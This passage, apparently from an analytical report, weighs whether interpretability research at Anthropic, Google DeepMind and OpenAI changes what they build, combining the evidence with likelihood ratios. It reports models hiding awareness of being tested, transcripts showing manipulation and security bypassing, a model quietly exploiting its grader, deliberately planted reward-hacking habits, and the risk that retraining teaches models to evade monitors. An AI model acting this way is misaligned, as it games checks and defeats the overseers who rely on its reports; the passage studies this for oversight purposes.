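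OpenAI had a similar need last summer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that its staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches when Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an Anthropic-backed interpretability start-up. A company does not consider spending $5 billion just to impress recruits. But Goodfire's technology could help OpenAI make better products as well as safer ones, and considering a purchase costs very little.

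### What the findings have changed

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 are a well-known example of interpretability affecting a safety assessment. The model showed almost no misaligned behaviour, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, some misaligned behaviour became more common, so the original score had made the model look better than it was. Neel Nanda names this work as an influence in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's change of approach.

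Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card (a long model card), describes software that flagged training transcripts in which particular features were unusually active. This uncovered episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one transcript, a feature that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label helps reviewers choose which transcripts to read when there are too many to read them all, but it does not show that the model felt guilty. Yalvaçer adds, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, that Anthropic again looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so, and studied the effects of suppressing that awareness.

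The clearest finding about the next generation, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, came from coding exercises that gave the model many opportunities to cheat the software grading it. Digital Applied (2026) reports that about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of the grader, and that in 6% the model actively exploited it. The model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning. The effect was on how the model presented its work, for example with more hedging, not on the code.

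Anthropic has not given any of these findings as its reason for restricting a release. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of a "large increase in capabilities", and Anthropic (2026) likewise cites the next model's "powerful capabilities" in explaining how it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Interpretability has clearly changed how Anthropic assesses its models, but it is less clear how much it has changed the models themselves. Engineers who read a flagged transcript might well correct the training exercise that encouraged the behaviour, which would be a substantive change. A funder or regulator should ask for a dated example that gives the finding, the change to training and the result of repeating the test.

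They should also ask whether an easier method would have found the same thing. In a blind exercise that Anthropic ran, one group trained a model with a hidden fault and four other teams investigated it. The model had learned 52 habits for getting higher scores from the software that grades its answers during training. Amodei reports that several teams found the fault, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams also had a sample of the training data, which they could search without looking inside the model, so the exercise shows that interpretability can help an investigation but not that it was necessary.

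Google DeepMind published a less favourable comparison in March 2025. Its researchers tried to use sparse autoencoders to recognise harmful requests, including types absent from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples to detect a single property, such as harmful intent, in a model's internal activity. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

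The result counts more against sparse autoencoders than against looking inside models in general, because a probe also reads a model's internal activity. It also shows why a company's announcement that it has found millions of features is weak evidence that it can catch a dangerous request. In a more recent experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, tools that read internal activity did not help to predict a model's behaviour, which suggests that the problem is not limited to sparse autoencoders.

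Lindsey's argument supports the opposite conclusion. Reading a model's written reasoning is the obvious easy alternative, but it will become less dependable if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An interpretability tool that adds little today may then become necessary.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers raise a more basic objection, that "detection is not prevention". They apply it to monitoring written reasoning as well as to interpretability, and the institute advises Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. A monitor that flags a model planning to deceive its users protects nobody unless someone has the authority to stop the model and knows how to correct it. If developers retrain the model until the monitor stops flagging it, the model may have lost the tendency to deceive, or it may have learned to deceive in a way that the monitor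 misses.

Anthropic could fairly reply that developers can't fix a fault they haven't found, and that they need detection to check whether prevention worked. That is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't answer the objection when a company presents a list of detected problems as evidence that its model is safe.

### What the companies study less

A company's choice of research subjects may also reveal something about its motives. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers from five companies and six universities for words related to high-risk uses and effects. They adjusted the counts for each institution's share of the authors. The percentages below are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

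| Subject | Companies | Universities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 9 papers (0.6%) | 53 papers (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 papers (0.5%) | 53 papers (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 papers (0.6%) | 36 papers (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 papers (0.4%) | 16 papers (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 papers (1.6%) | 28 papers (0.8%) |

The high-risk subjects together made up only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued one chatbot company over such harms. Companies gave more attention than universities to hallucinations, which customers notice and complain about.

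The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, not just of their safety research. The keyword search could have missed relevant papers that use other words. It also counted papers that are not about safety, and only about a quarter of the papers it found on medicine were about safety. Companies may do more of this work than they publish, since they hold the records of how people use their products.

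Strauss and colleagues think the companies have good commercial reasons to avoid these subjects in public, because detailed records could reveal bias or manipulation and help someone sue. They criticise Anthropic in particular for promoting interpretability while documenting criminals' use of Claude for recruitment fraud and malware, without proportionately increasing research on safeguards for models already in use.

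This gap fits the idea that companies prefer research that does not embarrass them. But interpretability research has embarrassed Anthropic to some extent, by showing that a model did well on tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Strauss and colleagues offer another explanation, that many researchers at these companies care most about catastrophic risks from future AI. Researchers with that concern would sincerely choose interpretability over research on misinformation. The gap is a good reason for public funders to support research on deployed systems, but it is weak evidence about whether interpretability programmes are symbolic.

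### Combining the evidence

The claim assessed here is that by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability research had changed what the company built, released or withheld. The next step combines this evidence using likelihood ratios, and the percentages below are judgements, not measurements.

| Evidence about Anthropic | Probability if substantive | Probability if symbolic | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
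| It funded the research for about four years with little or no commercial return | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| It uses the findings to assess its models and monitor their training | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| It cites capabilities, not interpretability, as the reason for restricting its most powerful models | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |

The early funding gets a ratio of only 2 because a company might have paid for the research to attract recruits. The use in assessments gets a higher ratio because it takes staff time and sometimes produces unwelcome results. The reasons for restricted releases count against the claim, but only slightly, since a programme could change how models are trained without ever deciding a release. The ratios multiply to about 5.3, so someone who starts from even odds would end with about an 84% chance that the programme is substantive.

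Other people could reasonably choose different numbers. A sceptic might think that a company with a symbolic programme would want impressive pages in its system card, while a supporter might think that such a company would never risk publishing what those pages contain.

| | Sceptic | Middle | Supporter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting chance | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Ratio for early funding | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
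| Ratio for use in assessments and monitoring | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Ratio for the stated reasons for restricting releases | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Combined ratio | 1.2 | 5.3 | 21.6 |
| Final chance | 29% | 84% | 97% |

The sceptic's estimate barely changes, while the supporter becomes almost certain. Most of their disagreement comes from the starting chance and the second ratio. If the sceptic accepted the middle ratio of 4 for Anthropic's use of the findings, the sceptic's final chance would rise from 29% to 44%. They would therefore do better to discuss what Anthropic does with a flagged transcript than why it first funded the research.

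A dated example of a change to training could bring them closer together. Suppose a company with a substantive programme has a 40% chance of publishing a convincing example, and a company with a symbolic programme has a 4% chance, because it would have to exaggerate. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises the sceptic's probability that the programme is substantive from 29% to 80%. If an independent reviewer confirmed the change, little uncertainty would remain, since the change itself would make the programme substantive.

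Counting the same evidence several times can easily produce a confident answer. Someone could treat the tests of Sonnet 4.5, the flagged transcripts from Mythos Preview, the hidden awareness of grading in Mythos 5 and the team's new priorities as four separate reasons to believe Anthropic. If each has a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 16 instead of 2, and the sceptic's final probability rises from 29% to 76% even though their opinion of Anthropic hasn't changed.

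These four items are closely related because they come from the same company and mostly reflect one decision to use interpretability in assessments and write about it. Blog posts that summarise the system cards add no independent evidence, because they repeat Anthropic's own account. How much each new item adds depends on how probable it was given what the reader already knew. After the first such analysis, another might have a 95% chance of appearing if the programme is substantive and 85% if it is symbolic, a ratio of about 1.1. Three further items of this kind would raise the middle estimate only from 84% to 88%.

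The same care applies to evidence against a programme. The objections that "detection is not prevention" and that no release decision has been based on interpretability are largely the same complaint, that the findings have not led to enough action. Giving each a ratio of 0.5 would be too hard on Anthropic.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI need separate estimates. Google DeepMind's team published a failure and changed direction, which counts in the company's favour because a company that wanted only admiration would have little reason to do so. However, this is better evidence of honest research than of an effect on products, so a likelihood ratio of 2 seems generous enough. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 67%. Checking the company's system cards for uses like Anthropic's would give a firmer answer.

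OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its former Superalignment team used GPT-4 to explain individual units of an older model, GPT-2. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire among four outside organisations that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

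The interest in Goodfire and the new assessments suggest that OpenAI wants to use interpretability, but they are too recent to have changed much. A ratio of 1.5, which gives 60% from even odds, seems about right for now. Goodfire's findings could soon justify a higher or lower figure. OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire, and OpenAI's main rival is one of its backers, which is relevant when weighing those findings.
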